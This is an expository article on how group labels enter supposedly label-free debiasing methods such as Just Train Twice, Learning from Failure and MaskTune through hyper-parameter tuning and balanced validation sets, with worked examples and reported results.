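# Hidden group labels in hyper-parameter selection: how tuning on fairness metrics undermines label-free debiasing

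## How group labels enter through the choice of hyper-parameters

Debiasing methods train a machine-learning model so that its mistakes do not fall mainly on one group of people or one kind of example. Many need a group label for every training example, which records the group the example belongs to, such as the gender of the person in a photograph. These labels are expensive, and for some data they are impossible to obtain. Researchers have therefore proposed label-free debiasing methods, which they describe as working without group labels.

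Calling a method "label-free" can mean that it uses no group labels while training a model, or that it uses none at any point, including when a developer compares several trained models and keeps one. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, observe that many nominally label-free methods still need group labels for validation or tuning.

### Training, validation and test data

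A classifier assigns each input to one of several classes, such as "waterbird" or "landbird" for a photograph. Its developers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit the model's internal parameters on the training set, by default with standard training, which minimises the average loss, a numerical penalty for wrong predictions. Papers call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Developers keep the validation set out of training and use it to choose among trained models. They then use the test set to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new data. This estimate is reliable only if the test set played no part in the choice, so the sample code in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, makes its predictions on the test data once, after every choice has been made using other data.

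Hyper-parameters are settings that a developer chooses and training does not learn. They include the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), the number of epochs (passes through the training set) and, in a debiasing method, the strength of the debiasing term. The stopping point is also a hyper-parameter. Under early stopping, a developer scores the model on the validation set during training and keeps the version with the best score. Model selection means choosing all of these settings, including the stopping point.

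The number of candidates can be large. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, and used a validation score to choose both the combination and the epoch. On one dataset, training ran for 360 epochs, giving about 18,000 possible choices per method, not counting repeated runs.

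### Spurious correlations and four benchmarks

A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in most of the data but has nothing to do with the task. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which 98% of the images show cows on grass. A model that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass reaches 98% accuracy but may miss every cow on a road. Examples that break the correlation, such as the cow on a road, are called bias-conflicting, and those that follow it are called bias-aligned.

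Much of the research relies on a few datasets with known correlations of this kind. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Bird type and background define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. The same researchers used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, to test hair-colour classification, where blondness correlates with gender. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men.

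CivilComments is a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not, where toxicity correlates with the mention of identities such as Muslim, Black or female. The commonly used version comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on data unlike their training data. These three datasets remain standard. For example, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports results on all of them.

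For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations. The model has to predict each person's occupation from the rest of the text, and the group label is the person's gender, which they inferred from pronouns. Deleting first names and pronouns narrowed the differences between women and men but did not remove them.

Standard training gives high average accuracy on these datasets but much lower accuracy in the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues' model classified 97.3% of Waterbirds test images correctly on average and 60.0% in its worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. For CivilComments, *WILDS* reports 92.2% and 56.0%.

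Models can do poorly on new examples from rare groups even when they fit those groups in training. Sagawa and colleagues' models classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in every group. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues constructed an artificial problem that makes the cause easier to see, with one spurious feature, one genuine feature and 1,200 features of pure noise. Standard training produced a model that separated the majority examples by the spurious feature and memorised the minority examples by their noise. New minority examples have different noise, so this memorisation does not help the model classify them.

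### Three measures and what they require

Overall accuracy is the share of all examples that the model classifies correctly, whatever their group. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. For a model $f$ and examples with input $x_i$, true class $y_i$ and group $g_i$,

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}(f)=\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

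where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$ and the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

The true-positive-rate gap, which De-Arteaga and colleagues used for Bias in Bios, compares two groups within one class. The true-positive rate for women in surgery is the share of female surgeons whom the model classifies as surgeons. Subtracting the rate for men gives the gap:

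$$\text{Gap}_{g,y}=P[\hat{Y}=y\mid G=g,\,Y=y]-P[\hat{Y}=y\mid G=g',\,Y=y]$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ is the true class, and $g$ and $g'$ are the two groups. If a model correctly classified 60% of female surgeons and 75% of male surgeons, the gap for women would be minus 15 percentage points.

Computing overall accuracy requires only the model's predictions and the true classes. Worst-group accuracy and the true-positive-rate gap are fairness metrics, which compare a model's behaviour across groups, so computing them also requires the group label of every example. In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) define a fairness metric as a function of the model's predictions and the protected attributes, their term for group labels.

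### Model selection as a formula

Let $\Gamma$ be the set of configurations that a developer tries, and let $f_\gamma$ be the model that results from training with configuration $\gamma$. Model selection then means computing

$$\gamma^{*}=\arg\max_{\gamma\in\Gamma}\ S(f_\gamma,\,D_{\text{val}})$$

that is, choosing the configuration with the highest score $S$ on the validation set $D_{\text{val}}$. With overall accuracy as $S$, this is the rule that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues write down for a developer who has no group labels. With worst-group accuracy as $S$, the result depends on the group labels in the validation set. Altering those labels can change which configuration wins, and so which model the developer keeps. This remains true when no group label appears anywhere in the training loss.

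*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) examines models meant to work in settings absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that some papers never explained how the researchers had chosen the hyper-parameters. They argued that selecting hyper-parameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. By that standard, a method that claims to need no group labels must also select its hyper-parameters without them.

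Hyper-parameter selection passes on very little information about the validation labels, but a few bits can be enough when they decide between two very different solutions. A choice among 50 configurations conveys at most log₂ 50 bits, which is fewer than six. *WILDS* similarly states that validation metadata such as group labels enter model selection for its baseline models "implicitly (but very mildly)".

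Sagawa and colleagues' results on CelebA show how different those solutions can be. They used group DRO, which minimises the worst group's loss and does use group labels in training. With conventional settings, it reached 94.7% overall accuracy and 41.1% worst-group accuracy on the test set. They then made the penalty on large parameter values a thousand times stronger and the learning rate ten times smaller. Overall accuracy fell to 93.5%, while worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7%. A developer who saw figures like these and chose by overall accuracy alone would have kept the first model.

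### An example with two models

To illustrate the reversal with invented numbers, suppose a validation set has 950 bias-aligned examples and 50 bias-conflicting ones, and tuning has produced two candidates.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on 950 bias-aligned examples | 931 (98%) | 893 (94%) |
| Correct on 50 bias-conflicting examples | 20 (40%) | 40 (80%) |
| Overall accuracy | 95.1% | 93.3% |
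| Worst-group accuracy | 40% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy if both groups were the same size | 69% | 87% |

Selecting on overall accuracy yields model A, and selecting on worst-group accuracy yields model B. The last row of the table gives the result for a group-balanced validation set, where each class contains the groups in equal numbers. On this set, selecting on overall accuracy also yields model B. The formula for overall accuracy contains no group label, but the selection still depends on group labels because someone used them to assemble the set.

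How many bias-conflicting examples does it take for the ranking to flip? Let $p$ be their share of the validation set. Model B has the higher overall accuracy when

$$0.94(1-p)+0.80\,p\;>\;0.98(1-p)+0.40\,p$$

which simplifies to $0.44\,p>0.04$, or $p>1/11$, about 9%. The threshold depends on the exchange between the two models. Model B gives up 4 points on the common examples and gains 40 on the rare ones, and 4/(4 + 40) is the share at which gain and loss cancel out.

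In the real Waterbirds data, bias-conflicting images make up 5% of the training set, so model A would score higher on a validation set drawn at random from it. The validation set that Sagawa and colleagues supplied is half bias-conflicting, so model B would score higher there.

### Three routes for group labels

Group labels enter most directly when researchers use a fairness metric to select hyper-parameters. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a first model for a small number of epochs, $T$, and then trains a second model on data in which the first model's mistakes are repeated many times. Neither round of training uses group labels, but the researchers chose $T$, the number of repetitions and the ordinary training settings by worst-group performance on a group-labelled validation set. The method does far worse without those validation labels. The paper discloses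 this, and its subtitle claims robustness only "without training group information". The practice continues in *ProME* (2026), which describes a method whose first stage needs no group labels for the training data, but whose second stage uses group-labelled validation data to fit the model's final layer, tune the settings and select the final model.

Labels can also enter through a group-balanced validation set, which is harder to notice because the selection code computes only overall accuracy. The main case is Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues deliberately balanced its validation and test sets because a skewed split would have left too few rare images for reliable measurement. At the training proportions, a validation set of about 1,200 images would contain some 14 waterbirds on land, so a single image would move that group's accuracy by seven points. Sagawa and colleagues also warned that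 validation sets are not balanced like this in ordinary practice. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues regard the supplied validation set as a source of accidental group information. In their experiments, they restored the skew by weighting each validation image by its group's share of the training set. This correction uses group labels, but only to remove an advantage that a developer without labels would not have. CelebA keeps its original, unbalanced split, so selecting on overall validation accuracy means something quite different on the two datasets.

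The last way group labels can enter is through settings copied from earlier work that had them. Liu and colleagues varied $T$ between 20 and 100 epochs on Waterbirds and found high worst-group accuracy between 40 and 60. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues later tested the method on the same dataset and searched only 40, 50 and 60. They selected by worst-group accuracy, so they already had group labels. But a developer who borrowed that range and then selected by overall accuracy would be choosing among three values already known to suit the rare groups. That developer might never have had any group labels, and could report in good faith that the tuning used none.

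### Two senses of "leak"

In the cases so far, group labels leak into the model because they influence which model a developer keeps, although the method's description says or implies that they do not. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use the word "leak" in this sense when they discuss the Waterbirds validation set. As a result, published results overstate what the method would achieve for someone who has no labels.

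Labels can also leak to the developer, which harms people's privacy. An organisation may hold people's group labels in confidence, evaluate the models a developer submits and return only their scores on a fairness metric. Because each score depends on the labels, a developer who collects enough scores may be able to infer which group individual people belong to.

Either leak can occur without the other. Developers who tune on a labelled validation set they already own learn nothing new about anyone, but the labels still influence their model. Someone else could submit models only to extract labels from the scores, and never use the models.

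Both involve repeated requests for a score. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz already treated tuning as a series of such requests. When they allowed selection on data from the test setting, they limited each method to 20 queries, one per configuration, and ruled out early stopping because it would have required more. As an alternative way to limit over-use of the test data, they suggested adding random noise to each accuracy figure before the developer receives it. This technique comes from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what published statistics reveal about individual records.

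## Just Train Twice when it is tuned without group labels

In 2021, Liu and colleagues tuned three methods that train without group labels, including their own Just Train Twice (JTT), first by worst-group accuracy and then by overall accuracy. The results showed how much of each method's success came from the group labels in the validation set.

### How JTT works

A network trained on skewed data tends to learn the spurious correlation first and the exceptions later. Partway through training, the examples it still gets wrong therefore include a disproportionate number of exceptions. JTT makes use of this in four steps:

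1. Train a first model on the whole training set with standard training, and stop after $T$ epochs.
2. Run this model on the training set and collect every example it misclassifies. These examples form the error set, $E$.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second model on the new set, again with standard training. This is the final model.

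Repeating the examples amounts to minimising an upweighted loss:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\ell_i(\theta),\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda_{\text{up}} & \text{if example } i \text{ is in } E\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$ for a model with parameters $\theta$. Setting $\lambda_{\text{up}}=1$ gives standard training. The first model has to stop early because a large network trained to the end fits nearly every training example, which would leave the error set almost empty.

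None of the four steps uses a group label, but Liu and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on the validation set to choose $T$, $\lambda_{\text{up}}$, the learning rate, the regularisation strength (the size of the penalty on large parameter values) and the final stopping point.

Tuned in this way, JTT reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. Standard training, tuned by the same score, reached 72.6% and 47.2%. Group DRO, which uses a group label for every training example, reached 91.4% and 88.9%. The comparison also covered CivilComments and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a model must decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Averaged over the four datasets, JTT closed 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO.

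### What the error set contains

To see why JTT worked, Liu and colleagues compared its error sets with the true group labels of the training data, which JTT had not used. For each dataset, they took the group where standard training did worst. They measured recall, the share of that group that was in the error set, and precision, the share of the error set that came from that group.

| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data | Recall | Precision |
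|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% |

The worst group in Waterbirds is the 56 waterbirds on land. A recall of 87.5% means that the first model misclassified 49 of them, and a precision of 19.1% implies an error set of roughly 257 images. A value of $\lambda_{\text{up}}=100$ was selected in the search, so one epoch of the second round contains about 30,200 images, including about 4,900 of waterbirds on land. This raises their share of the training data from 1.2% to about 16% without any background labels.

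Landbirds on water, the other bias-conflicting group, make up about a quarter of the error set. About half of the set is waterbirds on water, which follow the spurious correlation. Liu and colleagues suggest that these images are there because waterbirds overall are only 23% of the training data. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, while replacing every image in the set with another from the same group barely changed it, at 86.0%. On Waterbirds, the first model therefore mainly contributes a good mixture of groups, so the error set is a rough substitute for the missing group labels.

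CivilComments is a weaker case. Toxic comments about each of the eight identities were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, while non-toxic comments about each identity were less than a tenth as common. The first model had mostly picked out toxic comments, the rarer class, which a developer could do from the class labels alone. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two classes does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

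### Learning from Failure and CVaR DRO

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trains two networks side by side, one deliberately biased and one intended for use. The biased network minimises the generalised cross-entropy loss $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability it assigns to the correct class and $q$ is a hyper-parameter between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual cross-entropy loss, this multiplies each example's gradient by $p^q$, which gives more weight to examples the network already classifies well. With $q=0.5$, the factor is 0.9 for an example with $p=0.81$ and 0.1 for one with $p=0.01$. The second network weights each example by the biased network's share of the two networks' combined loss. For example, an image of a waterbird on land gets a weight of 0.75 if its loss is 3 for the biased network and 1 for the other.

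CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training examples with the highest loss, a quantity known as the conditional value at risk:

$$J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta,\alpha)=\sup_{q}\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)\ :\ q_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i q_i=1,\ q_i\le\tfrac{1}{\alpha n}\Big\}$$

Here the $q_i$ are weights on the $n$ training examples, and the cap of $1/(\alpha n)$ stops the weight from concentrating on a few of them. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, showed how to optimise this objective on large datasets by computing it within small batches. When $\alpha$ is close to the smallest group's share of the data, the objective gives an approximate upper bound on the worst group's loss, whichever group that is. But a developer without group labels does not know that share. For CelebA, Liu and colleagues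 added the smallest group's exact share to the values they searched, and the search selected it. That share, 0.00852, comes from counting group labels in the training set.

CVaR DRO recomputes its set of high-loss examples throughout training, whereas JTT chooses its error set once. On Waterbirds, CVaR DRO's high-loss set at times contained as little as 20% of the worst group. JTT also did worse when Liu and colleagues made it more like CVaR DRO. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% when they refreshed the error set every 10 epochs and 88.6% when they refreshed it every 50.

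### Tuning for overall accuracy

The retuning experiment covers Waterbirds and CelebA. All numbers are worst-group accuracy on the test set, and the columns differ in the validation score used for tuning.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for overall accuracy | Waterbirds, tuned for worst-group accuracy | CelebA, tuned for overall accuracy | CelebA, tuned for worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
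| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |

Every method did much worse when tuned without group labels. The smallest drop was 14 points, for CVaR DRO on Waterbirds, and the largest was 53, for Learning from Failure on CelebA. JTT dropped 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. No range across repeated runs is given for these figures, but the differences are so large and consistent that chance is unlikely to explain them.

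All six results for overall-accuracy tuning are also below those of standard training in the same paper, 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. That comparison is unfair to the three methods, because the standard models were tuned with group labels. A fairer comparison is with the standard models that Sagawa and colleagues trained with conventional settings, which reached 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. Without group labels in the validation set, JTT did about as well as these models, reaching 62.5% and 40.6%.

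The Waterbirds result is harder to interpret because the supplied validation set is group-balanced. Liu and colleagues report an overall test accuracy of 97.3% for their standard model. It got 99.3% and 96.3% in the two bias-aligned groups and 73.3% and 72.6% in the others, which would average about 86% on the test set, where half the examples are bias-aligned. The reported overall accuracies must therefore be weighted to match the skewed training data. If they weighted the validation score in the same way, the experiment fairly imitates the situation of a developer who has only skewed, unlabelled data. Otherwise, the drop happened even though the validation set was balanced.

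### Why a few settings matter so much

JTT adds only two hyper-parameters to standard training. One of them, $T$, sets how many epochs the first model trains for, and its useful range is narrow, 40 to 60 epochs on Waterbirds. A model stopped too soon has learned little and makes mistakes of every kind, while further training past the useful range makes it memorise the exceptions, so they drop out of the error set.

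Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a mathematical account of the upper limit, although they were not studying JTT's settings. They analyse an idealised, very wide network that handles the spurious and the genuine feature separately. Let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the two features, and let $a$ be the share of bias-aligned examples. If

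$$\beta^s(2a-1)>\beta^c$$

then there is a time $T'$ before which the network, on average over its random starting points, classifies bias-aligned examples correctly and bias-conflicting ones wrongly. On Waterbirds $a$ is 0.95, so the condition holds whenever the genuine feature has less than 90% of the spurious feature's strength. A first model stopped before $T'$ would give JTT the error set it needs. But the theorem only establishes that $T'$ exists. Its value depends on the data and the network, and a developer has to find it by trial.

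The right $T$ also varies greatly between datasets, so a value that works on one is a poor guide to the next. Tuning by worst-group accuracy gave 60 epochs for Waterbirds and one for CelebA. Part of the difference comes from dataset size, but the number of parameter updates also differs, at about 4,500 for Waterbirds and 1,270 for CelebA.

However, a badly chosen $T$ may not be the main reason for the drop on Waterbirds. Liu and colleagues searched only 40, 50 and 60 epochs on that dataset, all within the useful range. If they kept the same search when tuning for overall accuracy, most of the drop must have come from the other settings. A developer who had to find $T$ from scratch without group labels could do even worse.

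The learning rate and the regularisation strength are the likeliest causes. The search on Waterbirds offered three combinations:

| Learning rate | Regularisation strength | Methods for which worst-group tuning selected it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | Standard training, Learning from Failure |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | CVaR DRO |
| 0.00001 | 1 | JTT, group DRO |

JTT needed the slowest learning and by far the strongest regularisation. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for overall accuracy typically led to weaker regularisation and longer training. Such settings can harm both stages of JTT, because its two models share them. A first model that learns quickly with weak regularisation may fit most of the exceptions before epoch 40, leaving few of them in the error set. The final model can then memorise the repeated images, whereas a more constrained model would have to learn what a waterbird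 looks like.

JTT improves worst-group accuracy but lowers overall accuracy. The version of JTT that did best on the worst group had 93.3% overall accuracy on Waterbirds, against 97.3% for standard training. On CelebA the figures were 88.0% and 95.6%. A developer who sees only overall accuracy will therefore discard the configurations in which JTT is working and prefer those in which it changes little. Liu and colleagues remark that JTT should do at least as well as standard training, given a large enough validation set, because $\lambda_{\text{up}}=1$ reproduces it. This reassurance depends on selecting by worst-group accuracy, because a developer who selects by overall accuracy can use the same flexibility to tune the debiasing away.

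The methods can still work at settings that nobody has tuned to the dataset. According to Liu and colleagues, the original experiments on Learning from Failure did not tune $q$. In those experiments, Nam and colleagues raised accuracy on bias-conflicting CelebA faces from 52.5% to 81.2% in hair-colour classification. This result is not directly comparable with the 24.4% worst-group accuracy in the retuning experiment, because the measures differ. But it suggests that the collapse came from selecting on overall accuracy and was not inevitable for the method.

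### What Liu and colleagues claimed

Liu and colleagues state in their abstract that JTT needs group labels on a small validation set for tuning. The column in their main results table records only whether a method uses group labels in the training set. They argued that JTT still greatly reduces the number of group labels needed, since the standard validation sets are two to ten times smaller than the training sets, and JTT often still performed well when they shrank the validation sets further.

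The Just Train Twice paper also reports the retuning experiment, which is the strongest evidence against using its method without labels. It concludes from the experiment that all three methods still require group labels for validation, and calls removing this reliance "an important direction for future work". It adds that, beyond the cost of labelling, a developer must already know which spurious correlation to look for in order to label even a small validation set by group.

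The retuning experiment rules out the broader reading that JTT would protect unknown groups in a dataset nobody has examined for them. It does not refute the claim in the paper's subtitle, because that claim concerns training.

### Tuning in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still tune methods of this kind with group labels, as *ProME* (2026) does. Alloula and colleagues reran JTT in 2025 and found little benefit without group labels, which they state are required to choose its final model. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) describes JTT as tuning its hyper-parameters to induce bias in the first model, which is a fair summary of the search over $T$.

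Other researchers skip the search and reuse settings from earlier papers. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) looks for less biased subnetworks inside an ordinary trained model. In a test on CelebA without group labels in training, it followed JTT and used a first model's predictions as substitute labels. It trained that model for one epoch, citing the JTT paper, which had chosen one epoch over two based on worst-group validation accuracy. It also reported results for the three best random seeds, and picking the best seeds is further model selection.

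Fazla and Hashemi did no tuning or early stopping in their main experiments. Their method scores training examples and keeps a tenth of them for standard training, which gave 91.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. They took the learning rate and regularisation strength from earlier studies. On Waterbirds these were 0.0001 and 0.1, the combination chosen by worst-group tuning for CVaR DRO in 2021. With these settings and balanced classes, standard training on the full dataset reached 81.2%, compared with 72.6% in the JTT paper. Balancing the classes probably explains some of that improvement, and the settings may explain some of the rest.

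## Selecting on overall validation accuracy and the "price of unawareness"

Retuning JTT showed that selecting on overall validation accuracy can work very badly. In 2024, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues examined why it fails, measured how much it harms three debiasing methods, and proposed a fourth method with no settings of its own to tune.

### Why overall accuracy favours biased models

Developers usually draw the validation set from the same source as the training set, so both contain the same spurious correlation. A model that recognises waterbirds by the water will therefore classify nearly all the validation images correctly. In 2025, Alloula and colleagues measured how much this can inflate validation accuracy. Their standard model for handwritten digits had 94.3% overall accuracy on a validation set with the training correlation and 69.8% on a test set without it. On CelebA, the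 figures were 95.4% and 86.5%.

Relying on overall accuracy can also end training too soon. A network that has learned the spurious correlation must partly unlearn it before it classifies the exceptions correctly. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, for 50 epochs on Waterbirds. For part of that time, its accuracy on bias-aligned validation images fell and then recovered, while its accuracy on bias-conflicting images kept rising. Bias-aligned images dominate the average, so overall accuracy dipped as well.

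Such a dip can cause early stopping to end training too soon. In their main experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues stopped training when validation accuracy had not improved by more than 0.001 in five epochs. Under that rule, a longer dip leaves the developer with a model from before the unlearning. The curves come from one network on one dataset, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

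### Restoring the skew in the Waterbirds validation set

To keep group information from entering through the balanced Waterbirds validation set, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues selected on a weighted accuracy:

$$\text{Acc}_w(f)=\sum_{g}\pi_g\,\text{Acc}_g(f)$$

where $\text{Acc}_g(f)$ is the model's accuracy on validation images from group $g$, and $\pi_g$ is that group's share of the training set. The image counts in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) make it possible to work out what the weighting does.

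| Group | Training images | Validation images | Share of plain accuracy | Share of weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 38.9% | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 38.9% | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 11.1% | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 11.1% | 22.0% |

Suppose a debiasing method raises accuracy on waterbirds on land by 50 points. Plain accuracy on the supplied validation set rises by 5.5 points, but weighted accuracy rises by only 0.6 points, and a one-point drop in accuracy on landbirds on land would more than cancel that gain. A developer whose validation data came from the same source as the training data would see the weighted figure.

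### Defining the price

The price of unawareness compares the best model that a search produced with the one that overall accuracy selects:

$$\text{PoU}=\frac{\max_{\gamma\in\Gamma}\ \text{WGA}_{\text{test}}(f_\gamma)}{\text{WGA}_{\text{test}}(f_{\gamma_{\text{acc}}})},\qquad \gamma_{\text{acc}}=\arg\max_{\gamma\in\Gamma}\ \text{Acc}_{\text{val}}(f_\gamma)$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the set of candidate configurations and WGA is worst-group accuracy. A price of 1 means that selecting on overall accuracy gave the candidate with the highest worst-group accuracy. A price of 2 means that another candidate had twice the worst-group accuracy of the selected one.

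The numerator comes from an oracle that selects the best model using the test set. No developer could select this way, even with a group label for every validation example. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose the test set because small validation sets may contain almost nobody from the rarest group. They used 15% of CelebA's validation images, which leaves about 27 blond men, so the standard error of that group's accuracy would be more than nine points. Using the test set also guarantees a price of at least 1, but the numerator then partly reflects luck, which can raise it more when there are more candidates. The search covered 25 combinations for JTT on most datasets but only seven values each for Learning from Failure and MaskTune.

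Two other decisions make the price look smaller. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues dropped candidates with zero worst-group accuracy to keep the ratio finite, although a developer without labels could not have known to drop them. They also fixed the learning rate and regularisation strength at the values they had selected for standard training by overall accuracy, so the price covers only the settings specific to each debiasing method. For JTT, this leaves out the learning rate and regularisation strength, which probably did most of the harm in the 2021 retuning.

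### What the three methods lost

The comparison covered JTT, Learning from Failure and MaskTune. MaskTune (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) starts with a model from standard training and computes a heat map for each training image, showing which pixels contributed most to the prediction. It blanks out every pixel whose heat exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and trains the model for one more epoch on the masked images. If the model had been relying on the background, the mask hides it, and the model has to learn to use other features.

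The experiments used Waterbirds, CelebA and three less familiar datasets. In Even-Odd, the model classifies a handwritten digit as odd or even, and colour matches the answer for 99% of the digits. In cMNIST, the model identifies the digit, and each digit appears in its own colour 98% of the time. BAR contains photographs of six actions, such as climbing and fishing, each tied to a typical scene. It has no group labels, so its figures are for the worst class on a test set with unusual scenes.

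Each cell gives the test worst-group accuracy of the model with the highest validation accuracy, followed by the price of unawareness. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Dataset | Standard training | Learning from Failure | JTT | MaskTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-Odd | 56.0%, 1.12 | 3.0%, 5.26 | 79.3%, 1.25 | 72.8%, 1.00 |
| cMNIST | 47.0%, 1.00 | 48.5%, 1.29 | 57.2%, 1.08 | 13.9%, 1.95 |
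| Waterbirds | 44.9%, 1.03 | 51.1%, 1.32 | 44.5%, 1.36 | 35.7%, 1.53 |
| CelebA | 34.8%, 1.01 | 40.0%, 1.68 | 37.8%, 1.25 | 37.0%, 1.07 |
| BAR | 29.6%, 1.00 | 29.6%, 1.30 | 31.0%, 1.23 | 17.6%, 2.39 |

On Waterbirds, JTT did no better than standard training. Its price of 1.36 implies that its best candidate reached about 60%, so the search had produced a less biased model, but the selection rule discarded it.

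The price of unawareness is informative only alongside the accuracy it multiplies. The most striking number in the table, 5.26 for Learning from Failure on Even-Odd, is high because the ratio has a tiny denominator. The seven candidates averaged 2.7% worst-group accuracy, so even the best of them can have averaged no more than 19%, far below standard training. The method failed on this dataset whatever the selection rule.

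The price of unawareness was almost zero for standard training. Its candidates differed in learning rate and regularisation strength, and overall accuracy was a good guide for choosing among them. On Waterbirds, the eight candidates averaged 27.2% worst-group accuracy, against 44.9% for the selected one. For the debiasing settings, selecting on overall accuracy often gave a worse result than choosing at random would have given on average. The average JTT candidate on Waterbirds reached 49.6%, five points more than the selected one, and the average MaskTune candidate reached 46.8%, eleven points more. On CelebA, the average Learning from Failure candidate reached 45.6%, against 40.0% for the selected one.

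The selected values show how this happens. In Learning from Failure, a smaller $q$ makes the deliberately biased network more like an ordinary one. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried seven values from 0.05 to 0.95. Selecting on overall accuracy led to 0.05, the weakest setting they tried, on Waterbirds, CelebA and both digit datasets. The best values for the worst group were 0.75 on Waterbirds and 0.5 on CelebA. For JTT on CelebA, the appendix reports a selected repetition factor of 1, which would make JTT equivalent to standard training, but 1 is missing from the appendix's list of values tried.

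### MaskTune's two Waterbirds results

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues reported 86.4% worst-group accuracy for MaskTune on Waterbirds and said they used no group labels in training or model selection. In the 2024 comparison, MaskTune reached 35.7%. Much of this 51-point gap is unrelated to selection.

The two results come from different data. Before running their experiments, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed or corrected Waterbirds images that contained several birds or showed landbirds mislabelled as waterbirds. On the corrected data, their standard model reached 80.8%, so MaskTune added less than six points. In the 2024 comparison, standard training reached 44.9%. Whatever caused this 36-point difference between the standard models would presumably affect MaskTune too.

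Part of the difference comes from the backbone, the pretrained network adapted to the task. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues used a ResNet-50, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used the smaller ResNet-18. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), standard training with a ResNet-18 gives 45.9% on Waterbirds, so the low baseline of 2024 is normal for that network. Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% with a ResNet-50, so the larger network and its training settings seem to add about 15 points. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues attribute the remaining rise, from 60.0% to 80.8%, to their corrections. The corrections probably account for less than that, because Liu and colleagues got 72.6% from a standard model on the uncorrected images after tuning it with group labels.

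The remaining difference is 15 points, since MaskTune was six points above standard training in one paper and nine below it in the other. Selection is enough to explain this, because with a price of unawareness of 1.53, the best of the seven thresholds would have given about 54%, roughly ten points above standard training.

The balance of the validation set may have helped the published result, but the evidence needed to tell is missing. The 2022 paper gives training schedules for its other spurious-correlation datasets but not for Waterbirds. The researchers chose a threshold of two standard deviations above the mean heat because this "works better in general", and they explain the choice by how much of the image each threshold removes. If they judged "better" by accuracy on a balanced validation set, group labels unintentionally influenced the choice.

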